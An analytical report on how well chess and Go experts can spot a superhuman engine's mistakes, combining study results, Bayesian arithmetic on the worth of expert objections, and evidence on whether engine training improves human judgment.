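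The survey also asked people how confident they were, but von Hippel wrote about it while it was still running and gave no results. Smerdon later said that a few very strong players significantly overestimated their ability, but that doesn't show how confidence and accuracy were related across the whole sample.

The survey showed people an engine's opinion of every move and asked them where the moves came from, so the 54% figure doesn't prove that people can't judge chess moves. A cheater might have used only a few engine suggestions, and a strong human could have found some of those moves unaided.

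Preliminary findings from interviews suggest that a judge's expectations before a game can also matter more than the moves. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, by Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez, describes an experiment with 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500. Some played unaided, some had an engine throughout, and some could ask for an engine's advice three times. Only one of the unaided players suspected the opponent of using an engine. Players who had an engine themselves were more suspicious, even of unaided opponents, because they assumed everyone was playing under the same conditions.

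### Telling programs from people

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) had 24 players with an average rating of 1564 play eight blitz games each, with five minutes per player. Each game started from a roughly equal position after nine moves. Each participant played two games against a human, two against Maia, an engine trained on human games to imitate human play, and four against Stockfish, two at full strength and two at a low setting. An experimenter entered every reply after about ten seconds so that players couldn't identify the engines by their speed.

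| Opponent | Players said "engine" | Players said "human" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Stockfish, low setting | 30 | 18 |
| Stockfish, full strength | 36 | 12 |

The players were right in 115 of 192 games, or 60%. Three quarters of the games were against engines, so answering "engine" every time would have been right in 75% of them, but the players had no way of knowing that proportion. They recognised the engine in 56% of the engine games and wrongly suspected the human in 29% of the games against him.

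Participants did best against full-strength Stockfish, which they identified 75% of the time. But they nearly always lost to it, and losing badly is a good clue on its own, so this doesn't show that they recognised superhuman moves. Eisma and colleagues accept that differences in strength may explain many of the answers. Stronger players were somewhat better at spotting full-strength Stockfish and somewhat more likely to take Maia for a human, but with 24 participants neither correlation was statistically significant.

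The players thought aloud, and the researchers counted words such as "strange", "odd" and "illogical". These came up most in games against Stockfish on its low setting, where it sometimes chooses a move it ranks lower in order to play worse. Players therefore seem to notice when a program makes mistakes that a human wouldn't. But the counts cover whole games, so they don't show which moves the players were reacting to. Some people also took a blunder as a sign of a human, while others thought that only a computer trying to play down to their level would blunder like that.

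A person could be excellent at recognising inhuman moves and still be unable to tell which of them are mistakes. Move 37, for example, was correctly seen as inhuman, but that didn't settle whether it was a mistake.

### Brilliant moves and close choices

Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, collected 8,574 annotated games from the chess site Lichess, in which users had marked 820 moves as brilliant with two exclamation points. They trained a neural network to tell these moves from other annotated moves, using the search results of Leela Chess Zero and of a version of Maia that plays at a rating of about 1900. The network was right 79% of the time when half the moves were brilliant.

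A move's strength alone didn't explain whether annotators called it brilliant. A simpler model that used only Leela's estimates of the winning chances was right 61% of the time. When Zaidi and Guerzhoy artificially lowered Maia's evaluation of a move and left Leela's unchanged, their network became slightly more likely to classify it as brilliant. This suggests that annotators call a move brilliant when a strong engine rates it highly but a player of ordinary strength would overlook it.

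A brilliant move and a bad one can look alike from Maia's output alone, and it takes Leela's evaluation to tell them apart, which helps explain the problem that live experts face. The Lichess users usually had time to study the games and could have checked them with an engine, so their exclamation points aren't live judgments. *Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) measures surprise more directly, by how far a move departs from those people had previously played in the same position. A blunder that nobody had played before could score as high on this measure as a strong new move.

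The closest thing to a two-choice test of move quality is a mathematical model. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, supposes that a player chooses between the best move and the second best, and that the probability of picking the best is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Here Δ is the gap between the two moves' engine scores, and Δ₀ describes how fine a difference the player can detect. Barthelemy estimates from earlier data on players' choices that Δ₀ is about 10 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) for experts and 100 for beginners. An expert would therefore find the better move 73% of the time when the gap is 10 centipawns and 95% when it is 30.

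These odds get worse over a line of play. If a verdict depends on finding the best move eight times in a row, for both sides, the expert gets the whole line right about 8% of the time when each gap is 10 centipawns, and 68% of the time when each gap is 30. Barthelemy finds that lines are hardest for experts when the position is nearly equal. In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of positions were within one pawn of equality.

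The model probably overestimates how good experts are at judging superhuman moves. Its p, the probability that a player picks the better move, can never fall below one half, so it describes a player whose errors are random. Strong players might pick the wrong move most of the time when choosing between a superhuman move and the natural human alternative.

None of these studies measured how often experts recognise a superhuman program's mistakes or how often they object to its good moves. But we can still work out how much a verdict would be worth by assuming values for those rates.

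### From a hit rate to the value of an objection

Suppose 1% of a program's moves are mistakes. An expert recognizes 80% of the mistakes but also calls 5% of the good moves mistakes. These numbers are invented and probably generous to the expert.

Let b be the base rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. The expert correctly objects to a share h·b of all moves and wrongly objects to a share f·(1 − b). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a move is a mistake once the expert has objected:

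P(mistake | objection) = h·b / (h·b + f·(1 − b)) = 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495) = 13.9%.

If the expert lets the move pass, the probability is

P(mistake | no objection) = (1 − h)·b / ((1 − h)·b + (1 − f)·(1 − b)) = 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.9405) = 0.2%.

Counting moves makes the reason clearer.

| Out of 10,000 moves | 1% mistakes | 0.1% mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the expert objects to | 80 | 8 |
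| Good moves the expert objects to | 495 | 499.5 |
| Mistakes the expert lets pass | 20 | 2 |
| Good moves the expert lets pass | 9,405 | 9,490.5 |
| Chance that an objection is right | 13.9% | 1.6% |

The expert is equally skilled in both columns. When the program improves, it makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the expert raises about as many false alarms, so an objection is much weaker evidence of a mistake. Yudkowsky's advice to side with the program can therefore be right even if experts recognise most of its mistakes.

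An objection is still informative, because it raises the chance that a move is a mistake from 1% to 13.9%, while the expert's silence lowers it to 0.2%. Reducing false alarms improves the reliability of objections more than catching more mistakes does. If 1% of moves are mistakes, an expert who caught every mistake but still objected to 5% of good moves would be right in 16.8% of objections. One who still caught 80% of mistakes but halved the false alarms would be right in 24.4%. A worse expert, who caught 60% of mistakes and objected to 20% of good moves, would be right in only 2.9%.

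Results from a balanced test can be misleading, as with Zaidi and Guerzhoy's network. It recognised 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly flagged 15% of the others, so when half the moves were brilliant, 83% of the moves it flagged were brilliant. If only 1% of moves were brilliant and the two rates stayed the same, less than 5% of the moves it flagged would be brilliant.

People make the same error about cheating. In November 2023 the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik insinuated that Hikaru Nakamura might have cheated, because Nakamura had scored 45.5 points in 46 online games. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) estimates from the players' ratings that an honest Nakamura had about a 2.9% chance of such a run. Reading this as a 2.9% chance that he was honest is the *prosecutor's fallacy*. The paper uses a guess by Viswanathan Anand, another former champion, that one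 online player in 10,000 cheats. It also assumes that a cheater would be certain to produce such a run, which favors the accusation, and puts the chance that Nakamura cheated at 0.35%. With one cheater in 500 players, it would be 6.5%.

A commentator commits a similar fallacy by reasoning that a strong program would seldom play such an ugly move, so the move is probably a mistake. Nearly all of a strong program's moves are good, so even if only a small fraction of those look ugly, they can outnumber its mistakes.

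False alarms also accumulate. An expert who judges 100 moves in a game and objects to 5% of the good ones will raise about five false alarms, with a chance of well over 99% of raising at least one. *Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) describes the same problem in cheating detection when officials test a player repeatedly during a tournament. It proposes a running score that starts at 1 and, if the player is honest, has an expected value of at most 1 at any later time. An honest player's score then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the officials look. An overseer could use a similar score to notice that a system has started to err more often, but the score wouldn't show which moves to reject.

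### How often strong programs err

Researchers can measure the base rate of mistakes exactly only where a game is solved. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared the two engines with tablebases in endings of three to five pieces. Using only their neural networks, without search, both engines made mistakes in between 1% and 2% of positions. In drawn endings of queen against rook, however, Stockfish's network erred almost 10% of the time. Even a small search removed a large share of the errors in the endings where Sadmine and colleagues tried it.

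Husna and Müller's *Analysing KataGo* (2025) did the same for Go, using endgame puzzles that a program can solve exactly. After a short search, KataGo chose a correct move in more than 98% of the easier positions but in only 74% to 77% of the hardest puzzles. More search usually helped, but in one puzzle KataGo found a winning move after a short search and switched to a losing one after a longer search. Husna and Müller also note that when researchers solved the board game awari, the two top programs, which people had assumed to be almost perfect, turned out to have chosen correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time.

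A base rate of 1% is therefore not absurd, but no single figure fits every position. The same engine can be nearly perfect in one type of position and wrong a quarter of the time in another. An expert who knows the type of position can start from a better estimate than the engine's overall error rate.

### When a veto pays

Suppose that the expert can reject a move and have a sound one played instead. Let L be the loss avoided by rejecting a mistake and C the cost of rejecting a good move. If p is the probability that a move is a mistake, rejecting it pays when

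p·L > (1 − p)·C, or equivalently L/C > (1 − p)/p.

If 1% of moves are mistakes, the expert wrongly objects to 495 good moves for every 80 mistakes caught. Acting on the objections therefore helps only if letting a mistake through does more than 495/80, or about 6.2, times as much harm as rejecting a good move. If 0.1% of moves are mistakes, the threshold is 499.5/8, or about 62.

The expert approves 9,405 good moves and 20 mistakes, so if a mistake does more than about 470 times as much harm as rejecting a good move, it is better to reject even the moves the expert approves. The expert's verdicts should therefore affect which moves are played only when that ratio is between about 6 and 470. Below that range the program should play unsupervised, and above it the program should not play at all.

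In a real game, someone has to choose a move to replace the one the expert rejects. Suppose the program has an 80% chance of winning after a good move of its own, 77% after the expert's choice, and 60% after a typical mistake. Rejecting a mistake then raises the program's chance of winning by 17 percentage points, and rejecting a good move lowers it by 3. The ratio of gain to loss is 5.7, slightly too low to justify a veto even if 1% of the program's moves are mistakes. If a typical mistake left the program with a 55% chance, the ratio would be 7.3, high enough to justify the veto.

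The calculation gives every rejected good move the same weight, but experts probably reject superhuman moves more often than other good moves. Suppose that 2% of the program's good moves are superhuman, and that the expert objects to half of those and to 4% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still about 5%, but superhuman moves account for about 20% of the false alarms. Vetoing every move the expert objects to would remove half of the program's superhuman moves.

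### The mistakes that remain

The most doubtful assumption in this arithmetic is that the hit rate stays constant. As a program improves, it may first stop making the mistakes that people can see. Suppose it makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 moves, and the expert can recognise 80 of them. If a new version eliminates 72 of those 80 and none of the other 20, it makes 28 mistakes, of which the expert catches eight. The hit rate has fallen from 80% to 29% although the expert is as good as before, and only 1.6% of the expert's objections are now correct.

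*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) distinguishes two types of weakness in Go programs. In some positions from famous problems, the program gives the brilliant solution almost no chance, but its wrong move still looks reasonable to amateurs even after they know the answer. The second type is an obvious error, in a position where ordinary players could do better than the program. A deliberate search found such positions in at least 58% of the selected games.

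Sadmine and colleagues found something similar in chess when they tested engines' networks without search. In endings where one side had only a king and a pawn, the networks sometimes gave up a win when that pawn was under attack. Human players usually don't miss the chance to capture it. With a queen and a rook against the pawn, 87% of the mistakes by Stockfish's network came in such positions. The full engine, which does search, would avoid many of these errors.

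People can therefore see some mistakes by superhuman programs, but researchers found many of the clearest examples by looking for them. An expert watching ordinary games might wait a long time to see one.

The expert's accuracy will also vary from move to move. Anderson and colleagues studied more than 25 million decisions by human players in endings with few pieces, and found that the difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's rating or the time remaining. Those players were choosing their own moves, not judging someone else's, but if the same is true of judging, a single hit rate for "grandmasters" will be less informative than separate rates for easy and hard positions.

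### Why famous moves mislead

People who mainly remember the strange moves that turned out to be brilliant will think experts' objections are less reliable than they are. When 1% of moves are mistakes, the expert above objects to 495 good moves and 80 bad ones, so 86% of the objections are wrong. Suppose people remember one in five of the good moves the expert objected to, but only one in fifty of the bad ones. They will remember 99 wrong objections and one or two correct ones, and will conclude that 98% of the expert's objections are wrong.

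A collection of famous failures, such as AlphaGo's collapse in its fourth game with Lee Sedol, would instead make experts look better at spotting mistakes than they are, because the errors that become famous are often obvious.

Kramnik's argument had this problem too. Nakamura objected that Kramnik had picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject the objection, citing the *likelihood principle*, by which the reasons for stopping an experiment don't affect what its data mean. This seems wrong, because the principle would cover someone who reported every game up to an arbitrary stopping point, whereas Kramnik was drawing attention to a remarkable run within a much longer record. If 3,500 games are divided into 76 separate blocks of 46, and every block has a 2.9% chance of such a result, the chance that at least one block contains it is about 89%. The real figure depends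 on who Nakamura's other opponents were, but a run that looks suspicious on its own could be almost inevitable over several years.

### Mistakes that matter most

A hit rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose a program makes ten mistakes, eight that each lower its chance of winning by 5 percentage points and two that each lower it by 40. An expert who catches only the eight small ones has a hit rate of 80%, but the two missed mistakes account for two thirds of the total loss.

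*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) shows that some moves in a game can matter much more than others. Keren had Stockfish play itself at reduced strength and let a much stronger version choose some of White's moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 points per game. Five interventions at random moments raised this to 0.585. A single intervention raised it to 0.656 if the stronger version waited for a move where its choice was expected to be worth about 0.2 points more than White's.

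Experts may well pay closest attention at critical moments, so their objections there could deserve more weight than the average rates suggest. But false alarms also do the most harm at those moments, because a superhuman program's advantage over the expert's own choice is likely to be greatest. Experts may also be less accurate in these situations, since Barthelemy estimates that they have the most trouble in nearly equal positions, where one error can decide the game. Judging by Smerdon's players, experts may also become more suspicious when their own predictions are going badly, whether or not the program is playing worse.

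### How to measure the rates directly

A direct test would use little-known games by a superhuman program and stop each one just after a move. A grandmaster or Go professional would see the game so far, but not the engine scores or the result. After perhaps three minutes, the expert would estimate the probability that the last move was a mistake. A probability is more useful than a yes or no because researchers can calculate the hit and false-alarm rates for an expert who objects whenever the estimate reaches 20%, 50% or any other threshold.

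The researchers would need to decide in advance what counts as a mistake, such as a loss of at least five percentage points according to a later engine with hours to search. They should repeat the analysis with other thresholds and a second engine, since Husna and Müller's example shows that more search doesn't guarantee a better answer. In small chess endings and suitable Go endgames, exact solvers could replace the engines, though these positions may not represent whole games.

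When mistakes are rare, measuring how often an expert catches them takes a very large sample of unselected moves. If 1% of moves are mistakes, a sample of 1,000 would include about 990 good moves, enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 5% to within about one and a half percentage points. But it would include only about ten mistakes, and if the expert caught eight of them, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Measuring the hit rate to within five points takes about 250 mistakes, and therefore 25,000 moves. At three minutes per move, that is 1,250 hours of an expert's time, or 12,500 hours if only 0.1% of moves are mistakes.

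Recruiting more experts to judge the same ten mistakes wouldn't solve this. Fifty experts would produce 500 verdicts, but if the ten mistakes were unusually easy to spot, all fifty would look more accurate than they are.

Planting mistakes is quicker, because the researchers could replace as many of the program's moves with worse ones as they liked. But these wouldn't be mistakes the program made itself. If a planted move comes from a weaker engine, a strong program's search would probably have rejected it, so experts may find it too easy to spot. The players in Eisma and colleagues' experiment seem to have noticed something strange about Stockfish when it was made to choose inferior moves. A planted move may also not fit the plan behind the earlier moves, and an expert could notice that without seeing why the move is bad.

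A better test would use an engine to search thousands of the program's games for natural mistakes, then mix 250 of them with 750 good moves. Judging the 1,000 positions would take one expert 50 hours, or ten experts five hours each. A quarter of the moves would be mistakes, so an objection by the expert in the earlier example would be right 84% of the time. That figure would apply only to the test, so the researchers would have to apply Bayes' rule again, using the two measured rates and the program's real base rate.

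A large share of mistakes might also change how the experts behave. People who expect one move in four to be bad will object more readily than people who expect one in a hundred, which raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Researchers could measure this effect by giving groups different shares of mistakes and telling each group what share to expect.

The choice of good moves matters just as much. If most of them are routine, an expert can do well by objecting to anything strange. Each mistake therefore needs to be paired with a good move that is equally unlikely under Maia or a similar model of human play. An expert who only detects strangeness would then object to both equally often.

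The same pairs would allow a real two-choice test. Experts would see the program's move next to the best alternative, without knowing which was which, and say which was better. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score clearly below half on superhuman moves would show that human judgment was misleading. The test would be easier than live commentary in one respect, because a commentator has to find the alternative alone.

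## Whether experience and teaching make experts better judges

Go professionals have had about ten years to study superhuman programs, and chess players have had longer, so their verdicts may be better now than in 2016 or 1997. A Go player who has seen engines play many early shoulder hits will recognise the next one and probably won't call it a mistake. To understand why the move works, the player must also know which features of the position make it good and when the same move would be bad. Even a player who remembers and understands older engine moves may still misjudge an unfamiliar one.

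An expert who has only learned to recognise engine moves will raise fewer false alarms, but may approve a familiar-looking move in a position where it fails. Most studies of experts' progress measure how well they play, which makes it hard to tell whether they have become better at judging such moves or only at recognising them.

### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

The most direct attempt to teach experts a superhuman program's ideas is a chess study by researchers mostly from Google DeepMind. They released it in 2023 as *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives a revised account with the raw scores.

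They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help solve a task. Inside AlphaZero, they represent it as a vector v that they compare with the network's *activations*, the numbers that one of its layers computes for a position. To find such a vector, they take a position and compare the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with a line that the search rated clearly lower. If z⁺(t) stands for the activations t steps into the preferred line and z⁻(t) for those t steps into the inferior one, they look for a v that satisfies

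v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t.

Among the vectors that satisfy the inequality, the researchers choose the one whose entries have the smallest total size. This sets most entries to zero and leaves only what separates the two lines. The method must exclude v = 0, which satisfies the inequality trivially. When a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

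Schut and colleagues wanted ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training. From 1,308 of its self-play games, they kept 3,974 positions where the final program and a version 75 Elo points weaker chose different moves. Many of the vectors they derived from these positions were useless or represented things people already know, so they applied two filters.

To filter concepts for *teachability*, the researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student, one that agreed with the final program on fewer than 20% of a concept's positions. They trained the student on some of the concept's positions, tested it on others, and discarded the concept if the student didn't learn. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. Students trained instead on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

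To filter for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. A concept that passes this filter may still be familiar to grandmasters, because the comparison uses AlphaZero's representation of the positions and a player may know an idea that seldom appears in recorded games.

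### Four grandmasters before and after a lesson

The preprint names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked at home on three or four concepts that the others didn't see. They spent two hours on a first set of puzzles, one hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and two hours on a new set. The reported total of 36 to 48 puzzles per person counts the first set twice. With 12 puzzles in two hours, they had about ten minutes for each, as long as a live commentator gets for a slow move.

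An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning wasn't wrong. The papers number the players but don't show who got which score.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The preprint gives the last score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

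Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If it describes the variation between concepts, it should be at least about 0.32, given that average and the eight rises, three ties and two falls. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the gain, but the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

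### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

In one puzzle from the first set, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, which develops a bishop and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero preferred 9.Bg5. Black can chase the bishop away by moving a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, which gives the same position as the grandmaster's move except that Black's pawn is on h6.

That pawn matters because of a line that may arise a few moves later. After Black castles, the two sides exchange knights on d4 and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black then moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the threat and takes the knight, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White recaptures. White has given up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual values. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better. In the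 corresponding line after 9.Be3, where the pawn has not moved, White is lost.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever" and explained that with the pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing another pawn to f5 isn't so good, and White gets a target for a pawn attack. The grandmaster understood the position, and that understanding may have carried over to the puzzles, because the player solved none of this concept's four before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

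But a commentator watching 9.Bg5 live might well have approved of it without any lesson, since provoking a pawn weakness is a familiar idea. They could have done so without seeing the queen sacrifice. A correct verdict is therefore weak evidence that the expert understood the move, even when they can give a sensible reason.

### Other explanations for the gain

Every player had the lesson before attempting the second set of puzzles. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two sets at random, which rules out a deliberate difference in difficulty, but with only a dozen puzzles per player, luck could easily have affected the scores. They had compared their AI students with others trained on random positions, but the human study had no such comparison, so it can't separate the effect of learning AlphaZero's concepts from that of an hour of practice with hard puzzles.

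The grandmasters may also have learned simply to distrust the natural move. The puzzles came from positions that a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero got wrong, so obvious answers probably failed more often than usual. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to priming. Live commentators who habitually favoured strange moves would mistake fewer superhuman moves for errors, but they would also be more likely to accept the program's strange mistakes.

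Counting AlphaZero's move as the only right answer can also penalize equally good moves. In one drawn ending, AlphaZero advanced a pawn with 58...g4, which forces the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that other moves also draw and give a human opponent chances to go wrong, and called AlphaZero's choice "practically definitely a wrong move". All of these moves draw under best play, but a player who chose one of the alternatives would have scored nothing. The preprint describes another drawn position with many viable moves as a shortcoming of its selection method. The researchers didn't remove puzzles in which several moves were about equally good, so the scores probably understate how many good moves the grandmasters found.

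The biggest gap for this report is that nobody showed the players a move by AlphaZero and asked whether it was a mistake. They only had to find moves. The researchers also excluded positions in which AlphaZero's evaluation seemed unreliable. This made sense for teaching, but it removed the cases that could have shown whether a trained grandmaster catches AlphaZero's errors. To measure that, researchers could teach one group the concepts, have another spend the same number of hours on ordinary difficult puzzles, and ask both to judge moves from new games that include some of AlphaZero's real mistakes.

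### Moves that grandmasters considered and rejected

The preprint reports that in the second set, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else, which comes closer to a test of judgment. It calls this overthinking and suggests that the players fell back on strategies they knew better. It doesn't report how often this happened.

In one such puzzle White was behind in material, and AlphaZero played 18.a4, pushing a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as badly placed there and kept pushing the pawn to weaken Black's position. The grandmaster had foreseen the right reply but misjudged the resulting position. Before the lesson, the same player had found AlphaZero's move in another puzzle on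 this concept.

These notes are a reason to rely less on the earlier argument that a good move is easier to recognise than to find. The players considered the right move and still preferred another. They may not have thought it was a mistake, since a player can reject a move that seems only slightly worse. But if AlphaZero had played it against them, some might have expected to benefit.

Some of AlphaZero's moves also depend on long calculations that can't be taught in a lesson. In another puzzle it played 31.Qa1, keeping the queens on the board while Black had threats against White's king. The grandmaster had chosen a different move. After seeing the solution, they wrote that they would have been very worried about Black's attack, and that AlphaZero had a hard-to-find tactical answer. A player can learn that such moves sometimes work, but has to calculate again in each new position to know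 whether one works there.

### Redmond's verdict "for now"

Michael Redmond kept studying AlphaGo after the Lee match and recorded reviews of its games against itself. AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 15* (2017) announced one of them in November 2017, twenty months after the match. Redmond said that AlphaGo was doing something new with a *joseki*, a standard sequence of moves in a corner, and that he neither understood nor liked it. He added that he might change his mind, "but for now I'm going to say it's a bad move".

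Redmond also promised viewers an exciting "typical AlphaGo move" later in the same game. He had learned to recognise and enjoy the program's style, but an opening choice could still baffle him, even with no time limit and the whole game to consult. Fan Hui's practice against AlphaGo may have helped him come round to move 37 within hours, but Redmond's experience suggests that familiarity doesn't always help so quickly.

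The announcement doesn't identify the move or give an engine's evaluation of it, so Redmond's verdict can't count as either a hit or a false alarm. His wording is still useful because he gave a definite opinion while admitting that he didn't understand the move and leaving room to revise his view. Someone relying on him would know to seek a second opinion before acting on this objection.

### Better moves or memorised ones

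The evidence from Go as a whole is more encouraging. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin and colleagues used an engine to score decades of human moves. Scientific American reports that they found decision quality stayed roughly flat for 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to introduce new moves earlier in their games. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good play on average than familiar ones, but afterward more novelty was associated with better decisions.

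Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, summarise two related studies. Choi and colleagues found that the quality of Go decisions began to rise when a free engine of AlphaGo's type appeared in early 2017. The gain exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. An earlier study by Shin and colleagues used South Korean military service as a natural experiment. Players in the army, without access to the new engines, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The army players were close to a control group, which the AlphaZero lessons lacked, and the comparison makes it much more likely that engines caused the improvement.

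TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a self-described competitive Go player who practices with AI, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that Shin and colleagues' own data suggest AI has had a minimal effect on human performance.

Copying could explain part of the measured gain. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often people and engines choose the same move, and suggests that people copy engines' solutions and pass them on. Suppose a player makes 100 moves in a game, losing an average of 1 percentage point of winning chances on each of the first 20 and 1.5 points on each of the other 80. If the player then memorises an engine's opening and makes those first 20 moves perfectly, the average loss per move falls from 1.4 to 1.2 points. The player's moves now score better when an engine evaluates them, but the player is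 no better at judging anything after move 20.

Memorising openings still helps commentators avoid mistaking those moves for blunders, but only until a program leaves the familiar sequence.

### Imitation without explanation

Many professional Go players say they copy AI moves they can't explain. Michelle Kim reported in MIT Technology Review in February 2026 that players now train to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand its thinking, according to the version reposted by Fanatical Futurist (2026). Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* adds that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. His other moves aren't all mistakes, since a Go position often has several moves of nearly equal value.

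*Article*, a forum thread opened by Matovic (2026), quotes more of the report. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, says that top players haven't yet worked out the general principles behind AI's moves. Kim, a leading professional, says that AI seems to think "in a higher dimension", and that learning from it depends less on reasoning through each move than on developing "a gut feeling".

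An expert's gut feeling about familiar kinds of moves could still be reliable, even if the expert can't explain it. Professionals judged many positions by intuition long before AlphaGo, and a policy network also picks good moves without stated principles. Comparing thousands of one's own guesses with an engine's choices is a good way to train intuition because the feedback is quick and fairly accurate.

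Intuition without an explanation can fail when the position changes. A player who remembers only that engines often play a shoulder hit in a certain shape, and not that it works because a nearby group is weak, may still approve the move after that group has become strong. If an overseer asks the player to defend the verdict, the player also has no line of play or principle for anyone else to check.

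A match in July 2026 showed how strong AI-trained players have become and that an engine can still surprise them. Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favour, which *go lives* (Lantz) describes as roughly one extra move at the start. Shin lost the first game and won the other two. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the first game was a crushing defeat after KataGo played an early move he hadn't expected. Years of daily training with engines hadn't prepared him for everything in the opening, the part of the game that is easiest to memorise.

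Because of the handicap, Shin's two wins don't make him KataGo's equal. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts every human player's Elo rating below 3,900, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, but training with engines has clearly not closed the gap.

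### No measurable gain for the best chess players

In chess, engines like AlphaZero seem to have had less effect on the strongest players. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions in games played between 1985 and 2021 by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors, including their opponents' moves. They left out fast games, the first ten moves of each game and everything after move 60, and compared the remaining moves with Stockfish 16's choices.

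The top players improved gradually, at roughly the same pace as the engines available to them. Juniors improved suddenly around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet had become widespread. But Bilalić and colleagues found no measurable improvement among the best players from the neural-network engines of the late 2010s, "at least, not yet". Decision quality fell in 2020 and 2021, and the researchers think shorter time limits and the move to online play during the pandemic may be the reason.

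Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, called AlphaZero his "hero" and said that it had changed his style. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020 and began to give up material more often for long-term advantages. His measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best, but slightly below his early-2010s peak. Someone can adopt a program's style and be very successful without choosing more accurate moves overall.

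The chess results don't necessarily contradict the findings from Go. Chess engines were already far stronger than any human before AlphaZero, and Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new methods added less than 30 Elo points. Go players went from programs weaker than themselves to programs much stronger, so they had far more to learn. The two lines of research also cover different players and use different measures. The chess study leaves out the first ten moves, which removes some of the benefit of memorised openings, while the Go results may include it. The chess study also ends in 2021, so it could have missed slower learning, especially by players who were still children when these engines appeared.

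### When familiarity makes experts more trusting

None of these studies measured whether experts now catch more of a superhuman program's mistakes. Playing better probably helps, since an expert who finds more good moves has better alternatives to compare a bad move with. But long exposure to engines may also make experts object to their moves less often without improving the experts' judgment.

The expert in the last section caught 80% of mistakes and objected to 5% of good moves. Suppose that years of studying engines halve both rates, to 40% and 2.5%. If 1% of moves are mistakes, an objection is still right only 13.9% of the time. Over 10,000 moves, the expert raises about 250 false alarms instead of 495, but misses 60 mistakes instead of 20. Counting only false alarms would make the expert look like a better judge.

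Learning mainly from engines could also make experts' judgments less independent. In the fifth game of the Lee match, many commentators saw a winning line that AlphaGo missed. Players who practise by matching an engine's choices may learn to overlook what it overlooks. If they all train with KataGo, they may all share its blind spots, so consulting several of them would add less than it seems.

Chess and Go are also unusually good settings for learning from machines, because anyone can use a free engine to evaluate almost any position within seconds. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls games a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. In other fields, experts who judge an AI system's work may wait months to learn whether they were right, or never find out, so they will have a much harder time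 training their intuition.

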